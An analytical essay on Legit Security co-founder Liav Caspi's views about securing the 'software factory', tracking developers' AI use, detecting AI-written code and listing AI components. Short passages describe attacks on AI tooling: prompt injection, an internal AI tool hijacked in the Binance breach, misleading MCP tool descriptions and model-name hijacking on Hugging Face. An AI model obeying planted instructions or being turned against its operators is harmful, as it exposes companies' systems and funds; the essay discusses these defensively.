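# Liav Caspi on AI visibility and governance in software development

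## Who Liav Caspi is and why he starts from the whole software factory

Liav Caspi is a software security specialist and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Legit Security, which sells software that helps other companies manage the security of their development work. Since 2023 he and Legit have argued that organizations need to know where their developers use artificial intelligence and set rules for it. This argument grew out of an older one about what Caspi calls the "software factory", which is everything that goes into producing software, including people, code, tools, build servers and the automated steps between them. He treats AI tools as new equipment in that factory.

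Caspi began as an engineer, team lead and project manager in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, according to his profile at SANS, a security training organization. At Argus Cyber Security he worked on building security into car software. He then joined a startup that Checkmarx, a maker of code-scanning tools, acquired. There he led the architecture and product management of a tool that checks a program's open-source components, the kind of product whose limits he later wrote about. He founded Legit in 2021 with Roni Fuchs and Lior Barak, and is responsible for strategy, research and product management there, according to his SC Media profile.

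Legit raised $40 million in September 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Application security posture management platform startup Legit Security raises $40M* listed Google, the New York Stock Exchange and Kraft Heinz among Legit's customers. The company has kept adding products since, and in September 2026 it announced that its AI-driven repair service would also cover vulnerabilities in open-source components (Legit Security, 2026).

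Caspi writes that organizations need a complete view of their development systems, and his company, Legit, sells a way to get one. Most of the evidence he cites comes from Legit or other vendors. He may still be right, but this is a reason to look for outside support.

The sources for Caspi's views vary in value. The most direct are the posts he signed, of which Legit Security lists twelve between June 2022 and August 2026. He has also been interviewed in trade publications and quoted in press releases, which publicity staff often draft. The written descriptions of webinars and podcasts give topics but not his words; one example is Bregg's *Rethinking Your Secure Software Development Lifecycle Strategy*, an episode that Legit sponsored. Other company text doesn't carry his name. Even the signed posts are not purely personal, since his best-known one shares several sentences word for word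 with a Legit post that is not on the list.

### One code change, from laptop to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop fixes a fault in the payment page. The developer edits a file on a laptop, runs a few tests, and sends the change to a repository, a shared store of code and its history, on a service such as GitHub or GitLab. A colleague reads the change and approves it. A build server then automatically fetches the code, downloads the open-source libraries it depends on, turns everything into a package that can run, and tests the package. Another automated step copies the package to the company's cloud servers, where customers start using it.

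Engineers call this automated stretch the CI/CD pipeline. Continuous integration means building and testing every change as it arrives, and continuous delivery means keeping each tested version ready for release. The software development lifecycle, or SDLC, is the longer process that includes the pipeline, from planning the fix to maintaining it.

To fetch private code or put a package on a cloud server, the build server has to hold passwords or access tokens, which security staff call secrets. An intruder on the build server can change the program after the colleague has approved it, and can also steal the secrets that give access to wherever the program goes. Legit Security's *New Survey Finds a Paradox of Confidence in Software Supply Chain Security* describes build systems as trusted, automated paths straight to the cloud, and says most organizations do not treat them as critical.

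Several scanners may examine the payment fix on its way. One reads the developer's own code, another checks the libraries, and another looks for secrets left in files. Each produces its own list of problems, often without showing whether the affected program faces the public or sits in a test folder. Application security posture management (ASPM), Legit's product category, is software that gathers these lists, connects each finding to a system and its owner, ranks the findings and tracks their repair. Fuchs, Legit's chief executive, told Enterprise Security Tech that an internet-facing application handling financial data matters far more than a test project. He defined ASPM as a clear view of the full software factory, including its assets, owners and security controls. Under that definition, anyone who agrees that the factory needs watching has already accepted most of the case for buying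 ASPM software.

### The argument of June 2024

Caspi made the case at length on June 5, 2024, in *Don’t Protect Your Software Supply Chain, Defend the Entire Software Factory*, a post on Legit's blog. He thinks that security staff have let the phrase "software supply chain" shrink until it means code from outside. With one unstated step filled in, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. Attackers go after build systems and secrets as well as third-party code.
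2. Most security staff attend mainly to third-party code.
3. Nobody can protect systems they have not listed.
4. So an organization should begin with an inventory of everything in its SDLC.

The claim about attackers is the best supported, mainly because of the attack on SolarWinds, which makes the network-management tools sold as Orion. Intruders first entered the company's development environment on September 4, 2019, as KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported from SolarWinds' own account, and soon began testing whether they could slip code into Orion unnoticed. The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped investigate, described the intruders' tool, Sunspot, in *SUNSPOT*. It ran in the build environment and checked every second for the Microsoft program that compiles code. Whenever that program was compiling Orion, SecurityWeek explained, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version containing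 a backdoor. Because the swap happened during the build, a colleague reading the code in the repository would not have seen the backdoor.

Caspi writes that the attack affected 18,000 customers. SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred interested the attackers enough to receive further malware. By that account, the harm was smaller than Caspi's number suggests, but the lesson about build servers still holds.

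His example for secrets is the April 2024 breach of Sisense, a data analytics company. Caspi says someone hacked a GitLab server and used secrets stolen from it to get further into the organization. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported a similar account from two unnamed sources, who said the intruders found a token in the company's GitLab repository that gave access to its Amazon cloud storage. Sisense declined to comment, so Caspi is treating an account from anonymous sources as settled. His explanation of how such tokens end up in code is still plausible. Modern applications need hundreds of secrets, and a developer who tests code with a working key may forget to remove it or see no reason to.

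He also lists Kaseya among the compromised development pipelines, which looks like a mistake. In July 2021, ransomware attackers exploited flaws in Kaseya's remote-management product on servers that its customers ran, and Kaseya reported no sign of tampering with its code.

Caspi defends the step about listing the least. He writes that an inventory, drawn up with the development teams, lets an organization identify its critical risks and decide which to repair first. Staff could compile it by hand, he says, but he recommends automated tools because they are cheaper and more accurate. Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because some controls protect machines that nobody has listed, such as requiring a second factor for every login or making access tokens expire within the hour. Listing a system also does not protect it. SolarWinds almost certainly knew it had a build system for Orion,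 and attackers still compromised it. More modestly, an inventory helps staff find old build servers that no one has patched because no one remembers them, and see where the general rules do not yet apply.

### Narrow definitions and narrow practice

Caspi supports his claim about what security staff attend to with a survey that Legit ran among members of the Information Systems Security Association, a professional body. He reports that 71 percent of respondents focused primarily on securing third-party or open-source dependencies, while 29 percent adopted a broader definition covering every link in the chain. He does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question, and Legit does not appear to have published either elsewhere.

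Caspi describes one group by its priority, a primary focus on dependencies, and the other by its belief that the supply chain should be defined broadly. A security manager could count build servers as part of the supply chain and still spend most of the year on vulnerable libraries, and the published figures don't show which group that manager would fall into. The shares add up to exactly 100 percent, which suggests that respondents had to pick one or the other.

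Even a well-made survey of definitions would not show what organizations do. A company may guard its build servers closely but classify that work as infrastructure security or access management. Its staff would then give the "narrow" answer about supply chains while doing what Caspi recommends. To show that practice is narrow, he would need evidence about controls, including who scans for secrets, who patches build servers, and how often they do so.

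A study that Legit promotes offers some evidence of that kind. Enterprise Strategy Group's *The Growing Complexity of Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2024) surveyed 368 IT, security and development professionals in North America. According to Legit's summary, 91 percent of organizations had a supply chain incident within a year, yet nearly three quarters of participants thought their security programs were robust. Organizations used configuration checks and secrets scanning less often than other tools, which supports Caspi's argument. But dependency analysis was also among the less-used controls, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the profession is fixated on dependencies. About 64 percent had found more than 50 secrets in their code repositories. Legit interprets this as neglect, and it may be, but people who report finding secrets must have looked for them.

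Legit offers three possible reasons for the gap between confidence and incidents: respondents may not want to disclose weaknesses, may not know about them, or may be confused about what "supply chain" covers. The argument in Caspi's post depends on the third reason explaining most of the gap, but nothing in the study favors it over the other two.

Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether the development toolchain is a blind spot. Synopsys reported from an Enterprise Strategy Group survey of 350 people that organizations were beginning to see development tools, pipelines and repositories, as well as dependencies, as part of the supply chain. Anchore, which sells a dependency scanner, asked 106 leaders and practitioners about their main challenges. According to *Survey Surfaces Software Supply Chain Security Gains*, 46 percent named the security of third-party software, 42 percent that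 of open-source software and 34 percent that of the development toolchain. The toolchain came last of the three, but a third of respondents named it, which is too many to call it a blind spot.

The broad view Caspi was popularizing already had a name, and it also had institutional backing. In *Supply Chain Best Practices*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software, credits the United States Air Force with the "software factory" approach. The foundation's security group has also published a reference design called *The Secure Software Factory*.

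Putting dependencies first may also not be a mistake. According to BetaNews, the most common incidents in the 2024 survey involved previously unknown flaws in third-party code, at 41 percent. Known kinds of weakness in open-source software and container images were at 40 percent, and secrets stolen from code repositories were at 37 percent. These figures support guarding the repository as well as the libraries, but they don't support the idea that attackers have moved on from libraries.

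The recommendation seems sounder than the diagnosis. The SolarWinds attack alone shows that a company should secure its build servers, whatever its staff mean by "supply chain". The survey figure in the post is striking but adds very little to the argument.

### AI tools join the factory

The June 2024 post does not mention AI, although Legit had already given AI as one reason for its 2023 funding round. AI became central on August 7, 2024, when Legit Security launched a product for monitoring AI in development and used the phrase "AI-native software factory" in its press release. In a signed post for the company the same day, Caspi warned that developers were mistakenly using malicious models from public registries such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A downloaded model is a component, much like an open-source library. The press release also covered coding assistants such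 as GitHub Copilot, which suggest code as a developer types and so belong with the factory's tools.

Caspi joined the two ideas in an interview with CIO Influence. He advised technology chiefs to secure "the software factory, not just the software", and included AI generators with pipelines and tools among the things an attacker might target. He also called AI "your next supply chain" and recommended treating AI components like any other dependency, but with more scrutiny. The two slogans differ slightly in what they imply, because code from an AI assistant is hard to classify as either in-house or third-party. An outside supplier's model writes it, but the company's own developer accepts it into the company's repository.

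By August 2026 AI had taken over part of the developer's job as well. In *Secure Fast, Not Slow*, Caspi writes that Legit's own engineers spend most of the day directing coding agents, which edit files, run commands and submit changes themselves. The team now handles dozens of proposed code changes an hour. He writes that the company used to trust its code partly because trained people wrote it with care and other people read it, and that it can't assume this when agents write nearly everything. In the payment-page example, the safeguard at risk is the colleague who reads the fix. The post describes one company's experience and also advertises VibeGuard, Legit's product for controlling agents, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

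Others also include AI in the software supply chain. Forrester's *Make No Mistake — Software Is a Supply Chain, And It's Under Attack* lists AI models alongside build tools and open-source libraries as sources of risk. In a February 2026 survey of 400 professionals by the research firm Omdia, 40 percent ranked AI technology as the top risk, according to Docker's *Securing the Software Supply Chain in the Age of AI*. The figure measures respondents' concern, and Docker, which sells tools for packaging software, has a commercial interest in that concern.

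Legit has revised its account of its origins. An older company page, *Protecting Global Software*, says the company was founded because security teams had too much data and a poor view of development environments. It doesn't mention AI. The current page, *AI is changing software development. Security must lead*, says the founders already had a clear view of how AI was changing software. The older account fits Caspi's writing better, because he made the inventory argument first and applied it to AI later.

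The new equipment makes that inventory harder to keep. A build server generally stays where someone installed it, but a developer can, in minutes, set up a laptop with a coding agent and an MCP server, a program that gives the agent access to a tool or data source. Both can be running before any code reaches the repository, so an inventory that starts there will miss them.

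## What it means to see AI use, and what detection misses

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for security. The term follows "shadow IT", applications that employees adopt without the IT department's permission, according to *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI* in Communications of the ACM. One example is a coding agent that a developer installs on a laptop without asking. Doug Ross of the consultancy Capgemini gives a simpler example in the same article, in which a developer whose employer offers no suitable tool uses a phone to ask an unapproved AI website.

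Caspi mostly writes of "visibility". Legit Security advertised *Securing AI-Generated Code*, a webinar with Caspi, with a promise to explain "where visibility is lost". The term "shadow AI" appears in the company's *AppSec in the Age of AI*, an unsigned guide from 2025, and in "Shadow AI and Agent Visibility", the title of a segment of a 2026 SC Media webcast with Caspi. That title is weak evidence that he uses the term, because SC Media probably wrote it, given that the notes that list it misspell his first name.

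"Visibility" covers more than shadow AI. GitHub Copilot isn't shadow AI at a company that has bought it for every developer, but the company's security staff may still not know which projects contain code it generated.

### The case Legit made in 2023

Legit Security argued for detection in two posts in 2023, neither of which carries Caspi's name. In both, it warns of vulnerable code, copyright trouble and data leaks, though in one it also encourages companies to adopt coding assistants.

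Assistants learned from large amounts of unchecked public code, so they may repeat its flaws. Legit cites research that found vulnerabilities in about 40 percent of Copilot's code. Suggestions also tend to work without changes, unlike snippets from a forum, so developers may accept them without a close look. An assistant may also reproduce someone else's code without the credit its license requires. A class action from November 2022 accused GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of violating developers' copyrights in this way. Assistants also send parts of a developer's work to the vendor's servers, and Legit notes that Apple and Samsung restricted such tools for fear of leaks.

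Legit's remedy for these problems begins with knowing who uses which tool. A company could then set stricter rules for important applications and scan the affected repositories for copied code. It could also account for differences in copyright law between the countries where its developers work.

The argument is strongest for leaks, because code leaves the company when a developer uses the assistant, and nobody can discover that later by inspecting the repository. Flaws and copied passages stay in the code, so a company could scan everything for them without asking who wrote it. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, says organizations should check all code for security before release, "regardless of authorship". Legit could reply that careful review takes time and staff need to know where to focus. That is a fair reason to think knowing about AI use helps set priorities,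 but the posts treat it as a requirement.

### The February 2024 launch

On February 13, 2024, Legit announced a set of functions called "AI discovery". Legit Security (2024) described them as the industry's first. SiliconANGLE reported this only as the company's claim in *New Legit Security AI discovery capabilities help safeguard software development* (2024).

The product alerts security staff when someone installs a code generation tool. It shows which repositories these tools' users can open, a function Legit had already described in 2023. It also finds code that calls a language model, for example in a customer-service chatbot the company is building, and checks it for weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Finding calls to a model is probably the most reliable of these functions, because a program normally has to name the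 library or service it calls.

Caspi said in the announcement that Legit had already helped some customers see where and how their developers used AI, "which was new information for the team". He did not say how many customers, what they found or what they changed afterward. His statement is still believable, given a survey by the security company ThreatDown. ReversingLabs reports that 74 percent of organizations in the survey had found employees using substantially more AI tools than they had suspected. In 30 percent of cases, the number was four times what they had expected. The survey covers employees in general, so the gap among developers may be larger or smaller.

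Gary McGraw, who co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and wrote *Software Security*, made a stronger argument in support of the launch. He described a gap between what security chiefs believe about AI in development and what developers do. His institute had identified 81 risks of large language models, and he said that nobody could mitigate any of them without thoroughly understanding where AI helps deliver code.

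A company that scans every change reduces the risk from AI-written flaws without knowing which changes AI wrote, so "any of them" is too strong. The more modest claim that a rule about AI tools has no effect on a tool nobody knows about is sound. McGraw is an outside expert, though his comment appeared in Legit's own press release.

### What surveys say about the gap

Legit later commissioned Regina Corso Consulting to survey more than 400 security professionals and software developers in North America, and Legit Security (2024) announced the results on November 19, 2024. Ninety-six percent of respondents said their companies used generative AI to build or deliver applications. Ninety-eight percent believed that security teams needed "a better handle" on how developers use it, and 94 percent said they needed more effective ways to manage its use in research and development.

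These are paraphrases of the questions, and they vary. In Legit Security's *Unlocking the Power and Potential of GenAI in Software Development*, "a better handle" becomes "greater control". The difference matters because a security manager may know exactly which tools developers use and still lack the authority to restrict them. That manager would agree with either wording. Few people in security would say they already have enough control, so 98 percent is less impressive than it looks. The figure shows that respondents want better oversight, but not how many companies lack a list of their AI tools.

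Venafi, a security company, surveyed 800 security decision-makers in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. According to ITPro's *Security leaders are increasingly worried about AI-generated code*, 83 percent said their organizations generated code with AI, but only 47 percent had policies to prevent its misuse. Sixty-three percent thought it was impossible for security teams to track or police developers who use AI.

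Developers' reports of their own behavior are better evidence than security managers' opinions about it. Capgemini found that 46 percent of developers used generative AI and that 63 percent of those did so unofficially, or about 29 percent of all developers, as Communications of the ACM reported. Harness, which sells software delivery tools, found that 52 percent of developers "don't use IT-approved tools", according to ITPro's *Shadow AI is creeping its way into software development*, though that wording could include developers who use no AI. All of these companies sell products or advice related to the problem, and the exact share remains uncertain, but it is clearly not small.

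Most of these surveys predate the wide use of coding agents. In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* reported that 68 percent of organizations claimed high visibility into their AI agents, while 65 percent had a security incident with one in the past year. The second figure does not quite refute the first, though the Alliance, an industry body, treats it that way. An organization can see an agent clearly and still have an incident, and organizations that watch their agents are more likely to notice one. If both percentages describe the same organizations, at least 33 percent had an incident despite the visibility they claimed.

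### Access, use and authorship

When a company says it can see AI use, it may mean that it knows who has access to a tool, who used the tool on a given piece of work, or whether AI wrote a given line. Legit conflates these in its 2023 posts. It describes a function that shows repositories "accessible by users using code generation tools", then says customers can identify which repositories AI code generation has "influenced", which doesn't follow.

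A developer may have a Copilot license but type every line by hand. The record of Copilot access is correct, but if the company counts every repository open to this developer as influenced by AI, it will list code that no AI has ever changed.

Suppose a developer without a license asks a chatbot for a function through a personal account and pastes the answer into the company's payment page. The developer has installed nothing, and the code enters the repository under the developer's name. On a company laptop, network monitoring may record the visit to the chatbot's website, but it won't show which lines came from there. If the developer uses a private phone, the company has nothing to record. This is a simple case of shadow AI, and it isn't clear that any of the functions Legit announced in 2024 would catch it.

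An attacker can also take over a tool that the company knows and approves. In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on the company's own account, that they had earlier infected an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. They then used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other developers' systems.

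In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the hack was new because it involved the victim's AI rather than the attacker's. He thought the other steps were conventional, including an overly broad deployment permission. Binance presumably knew about its own tool, and a usage log might have shown only activity from a real employee's machine. An inventory would have helped mainly if it had led someone to ask what the tool could access and who could give it instructions.

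### Telling who wrote a line

Some rules, such as a requirement that a human review all AI-generated code, depend on who or what wrote the code. Legit listed this requirement among the policies its product could enforce. To apply it only to AI-generated code, a company has to know which code that is, and researchers have found this hard to establish.

The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech has been trying to trace vulnerabilities to AI-generated code since May 2025 through a project called Vibe Security Radar. For each publicly reported vulnerability, the researchers find the change that fixed it and use the code's history to find the change that introduced it. They flag the earlier change if it carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. AI agents then investigate whether AI-generated code contributed to the flaw, according to Infosecurity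 Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. By March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities among 46,831 advisories. Only 24 percent of the advisories came with a fix, which the researchers need to begin tracing.

The method works only where a signature survives. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code always leaves one, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Developers also remove signatures. The OpenClaw project relies heavily on AI-written code and has more than 300 security advisories, but Zhao's team could confirm clear signs of AI in only about 20. Extrapolating roughly from projects like OpenClaw, Zhao estimates the true total across open-source software at 400 to 700 cases, five to ten times the number detected.

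Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* explains that the team now wants to recognize AI-written code from the code itself, by how it names variables, structures functions and handles errors. Earlier attempts give reason to doubt this approach. In *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), researchers tried seven detectors for AI-written prose on code and found that they worked poorly. Programming languages have strict grammar, which leaves less room for the stylistic differences these detectors look for.

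Detectors made for code can fail too. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose language models on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one human solution and one from each of seven AI tools. Two of the detectors labeled almost every program as AI-written. They reached 50 percent accuracy only because half the programs in each comparison were AI-written. A company that used such a detector to decide which code needs human review would review almost everything.

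The best general-purpose model in the test, GPT-5-mini, was right 76 to 96 percent of the time, depending on which tool had written the code. But when Djire told it to consider wording and purpose first, its score for recognizing human code fell by more than half. Djire concludes that detectors go out of date as code generators change, which may well be true. The experiment shows, on a small sample, that a detector can fail on code unlike the examples its makers used. It doesn't show that detectors go out of date, because the test programs come from a collection published in 2024, the same year as the papers on the two failed detectors.

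Unlike outside researchers, a company can record authorship while developers work, for instance by requiring coding agents to sign their changes. That would cover approved tools but miss code that developers paste from a chatbot.

### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

Authorship matters for security only if AI-written code is riskier than other code. Legit's evidence in 2023 was the 40 percent figure, which goes back to Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), who tested a preview version of Copilot in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*

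Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios, most of them unfinished programs in which a simple solution could introduce a well-known kind of weakness. Copilot then offered up to 25 ways to complete each one. One scenario called for a C program that converts random numbers to text. Copilot's top suggestion set aside 32 characters of memory for results that could be longer, so the program might write past the end of that space. Of the 1,689 completed programs, about 40 percent contained the weakness the researchers were looking for. In the largest group of scenarios, the rate was 50 percent for C and 38 percent for Python.

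The figure describes how often Copilot failed in scenarios chosen for their danger, so it doesn't show that 40 percent of all Copilot code has vulnerabilities, as Legit's posts imply. No human programmers completed the same scenarios, so the study can't show whether Copilot did worse than people. In one respect the figure may be too low, because the researchers checked each program for only one weakness. CSET later found bugs in almost half the code from five models, but it also used prompts designed to bring them out.

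Two studies from 2026 compare AI-written code with human code. *SWE-chat* collected real developers' work with coding agents and scanned the code for vulnerabilities before and after each change. "Vibe coding" changes, where developers leave the writing to the agent, added 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes that people wrote alone and 0.15 for changes that people and agents wrote together. Some scanner findings are false alarms, and developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves.

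The other comparison favors AI. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), researchers had AI agents write Linux utilities, small programs that come with the operating system, and fed them random input to see whether they failed. The AI-written versions failed less often than the human-written ones in standard repositories. But a programmer directed the agents according to good practice, and random input tests only part of what makes a program secure.

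Supervision could explain why the results differ. In both studies, code that agents wrote with a person closely involved did about as well as human code or better, and the high rate of flaws came from work left to the agent. If that is right, a company needs to know how its developers supervise AI, which it can't learn from a list of installed tools.

### From visibility to insights

A critic could say that AI discovery changes nothing, because it gives security staff another list when they already have more findings than they can handle. Caspi has made a similar complaint about code scanners. In his 2025 interview with CIO Influence, he advised chief information officers to "shift from visibility to insights" and said data should be "actionable".

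Legit Security's 2025 guide, for example, reports that on average 17 percent of an organization's repositories have developers using AI tools without proper branch protection or code review. Branch protection is a setting that keeps people from changing the main copy of the code until they meet certain conditions, such as getting a colleague's approval. Legit writes that using AI to develop code isn't necessarily a risk, but that it raises the risk when another safeguard is missing. This fits the evidence that unsupervised AI code has more flaws. Finding these repositories is more useful than listing Copilot users, because it shows where a safeguard is missing and what to fix.

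Other insights are less reliable. In September 2025 Legit Security (2025) added a heat map that compares teams by the AI security issues they introduce, so that managers can see who needs training. The comparison depends on accurate detection of AI use, so a team that pastes code from personal chatbot accounts could look safer than one that uses approved tools openly.

Caspi's advice is therefore good, but only for AI use the company already knows about. Even in the 17 percent example, a company could turn on branch protection for every repository without knowing anything about AI. If it can't protect them all at once, the data would help it decide where to start.

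## Listing the models and other AI components in software

Caspi told CIO Influence in 2025 that developers should treat AI components like other software dependencies, "but with higher scrutiny". He said they should judge whether a model and its provider deserve trust, find out where their organization uses AI, and set rules before something goes wrong. They should also work out how an attacker might exploit an AI component, considering "how it's trained, where it runs, and what data it touches".

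The comparison with dependencies fits downloaded models well. As with a library, a developer who takes a model from Hugging Face gets files that strangers made, in one of several versions, and may pass them on inside a product. Some model files can also run code when a program loads them, so they can carry malware as a library can. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. Users added about 100,000 of them in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025.

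Models are harder to inspect than libraries, which weakens the comparison. A patient programmer can read a library's source code and work out what it does. A model consists mostly of numbers set during training, and nobody can reliably predict its answers by reading them. Users often can't examine the training data either, as the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that Legit joined in 2024, points out in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

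A company's program uses a hosted model by sending text to a provider's servers and getting an answer back. The company never receives the model as a file, and the provider can change the model while the program stays the same. A library, by contrast, changes only when someone installs a new version. So "higher scrutiny" has to mean checking the files of a downloaded model and repeatedly testing the answers of a hosted one.

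### From the software list to the AI list

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, sets out what an SBOM should contain. Each component needs a name, version, producer, license, identifier and hash, which is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The list also shows which components contain which others. When someone reports a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs are affected.

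An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, adds information specific to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries, published minimum elements for one in May 2026. For a model, these include its known limitations, how its producer trained it, and any earlier model it derives from. For a dataset, they include where it came from and whether it contains personal information. Other elements cover how data flows through the whole system and the security controls around it.

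The working group was thinking of the AI systems that companies build. A coding agent may write half of a product without being part of it, so a list of the product's components could leave the agent out. Caspi's view of the software factory implies that the agent should be listed too, because it is equipment that an attacker could use.

### An invented example

Suppose the online shop with the payment page builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about returns. A downloaded model sorts messages by topic, and a hosted model writes the replies. An MCP server lets the hosted model look up orders and issue refunds. The developers write the service with a coding agent. The entries below are made up.

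| Component | Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Producer and source | Example Lab, through Hugging Face | Who made it, and where did the shop get it? |
| | Revision and hash | Revision 4e1c, hash 9b27 | Is this the file the shop tested? |
| | License | Apache 2.0 | May the shop use it commercially? |
| | Training data | Unknown | What did it learn from? |
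| Hosted model | Provider and version | Example Cloud, version 3 | Whose model writes the replies? |
| | Hash | Unknown | Can the shop verify the file? |
| | Data use | Provider keeps messages for 30 days | What happens to customers' messages? |
| Coding agent | Version and underlying model | Agent 2.1, using Example Cloud version 3 | Which tool helped write the code? |
| | Permissions | Edits files and runs tests, cannot release | What damage could it do if someone misled it? |
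| MCP server | Version and hash | Version 1.2, hash c08d | Which program is running? |
| | Tools and their descriptions | Look up order, issue refund | What can the assistant do through it? |
| | Access | Reads and writes order records | What would an intruder gain? |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends writing "unknown" when whoever compiles the list has no access to the file, as with the hosted model. The shop can then see that it can't verify this component and will have to rely on tests and its contract with the provider.

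The MCP server's name and version don't show that a misled assistant could give away money. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) makes a related point about tool descriptions, which an agent uses to decide what to do. Changing a description can change the agent's behavior, so the shop should record the wording too.

### Why a name does not prove an origin

In October 2023, Legit Security reported a weakness in Hugging Face that it called AIJacking. When an organization on the site changed its name, Hugging Face redirected requests for its models from the old name to the new one. But another user could sometimes register the old name, which ended the redirection. A program that still requested a model under the old name would then get whatever the new owner had put there.

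Legit's researchers tested this by registering "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. When Legit reported this, Hugging Face replied that its existing mechanism for protecting popular names had missed this one, and blocked the name. The researchers found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more.

The problem persisted after the report. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described registering names that deleted accounts had left behind. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered models under some of those names. The researchers put their own models under these names and gained access to the environments in which both services ran them. Google now scans daily for models whose original publisher has disappeared.

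An AI-BOM that recorded only the model's name would have looked correct throughout such an attack, but the revision and hash would expose the substitution. Hugging Face advises developers to request a specific revision, so that the download fails if someone has replaced the model. This research by Caspi's own company, Legit, is good evidence for his advice. The lesson already applied to other dependencies, since Legit describes AIJacking as a variant of an attack on code repositories.

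### What Legit built

In May 2024, Legit Security extended the discovery functions it had launched that February to warn developers about models with unsafe files, insecure storage or a low reputation, starting with models from Hugging Face (Legit Security, 2024). Caspi said in the announcement that "nearly every organization" used models in the software it released, but gave no figures. The functions check where a model comes from and how its files are stored, which a scanner can do fairly well. The announcement doesn't mention testing how a model behaves.

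The AI Security Command Center followed in August. It gave security staff one screen showing the AI models in use, with a risk score for each and an alert when a risky one appeared. In Legit Security's announcement, Caspi called the approach "novel". Cycode, a competitor, describes a product that also searches repositories, pipelines and cloud systems for AI libraries, model files, access tokens and coding assistants. Cycode's description is undated, so it is unclear whether Legit's approach was new at the time, but a buyer could soon get much the same thing elsewhere.

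Legit added an AI-BOM in July 2025. The announcement (Legit Security, 2025) described it in one line as an "itemized breakdown of AI components", without naming the fields. Caspi's comment there was about a different feature that repairs vulnerable code. The AI-BOM follows naturally from his argument about inventories, but the announcement is poor evidence of what he thinks such a list should contain.

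In September 2025 the company extended the Command Center to MCP servers, which was sensible given how much an MCP server can allow an agent to do. According to TechIntelPro's *Legit Updates AI Security Command Center for SDLC Risks* (2025), which closely follows the company's own text, the product identifies models and servers, flags new ones, shows which are used most and rates the models' reputations. But a model's reputation rating is no help in answering the questions in the last two rows of the example.

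### Provenance and the Coalition for Secure AI

Google launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024 with members including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Legit Security joined within weeks. In a post for the company, Caspi gave three reasons for joining, which match the coalition's first three areas of work: the AI supply chain, help for security staff, and governance. The supply chain is closest to his own argument. He wrote that as models become part of software, understanding their provenance is "critical". The post cites AIJacking as a warning, though it misdates the discovery to 2024.

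Provenance here means a record of where a component came from and how it was made. Caspi wanted CoSAI to extend SLSA, a specification for such records in ordinary software, to AI models. Google (2023) had already explained that a signature alone isn't enough, because it can show who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, while an SLSA record also lists what went into building it. For the shop's downloaded model, a good record could replace the "unknown" under training data.

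CoSAI has since published some of the guidance Caspi hoped for. In its September 2025 paper on signing, CoSAI describes signed statements that a producer can attach to a model. The producer can vouch for the exact files, for the process and data behind them, or for a property such as a test score. Users decide which producers they trust, check the signature and compare the files with the signed list of hashes. An attacker who took over an abandoned account name could upload a model but couldn't sign it as the original publisher, so a company that required that publisher's signature would notice.

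A signature shows who made a statement and whether it has been altered since, but the statement may still be false. For example, a producer could sign an incorrect account of a model's training data. CoSAI's remedy is to stop trusting producers who make false claims, which helps only after someone discovers that a claim is false. The paper also says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

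Adoption is uneven. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, but Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that producers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about training and release to the model files. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) said a guide to judging the maturity of an organization's provenance records was still "coming soon". Caspi had promised that Legit would contribute to the coalition. The signing paper lists contributors from ten companies but none from Legit, though Legit may have helped in other ways.

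### Standards and official guidance

Companies can already write an AI-BOM in a standard format. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats for software lists, and both have begun to include fields for AI. There is less agreement about what a company must put in those fields.

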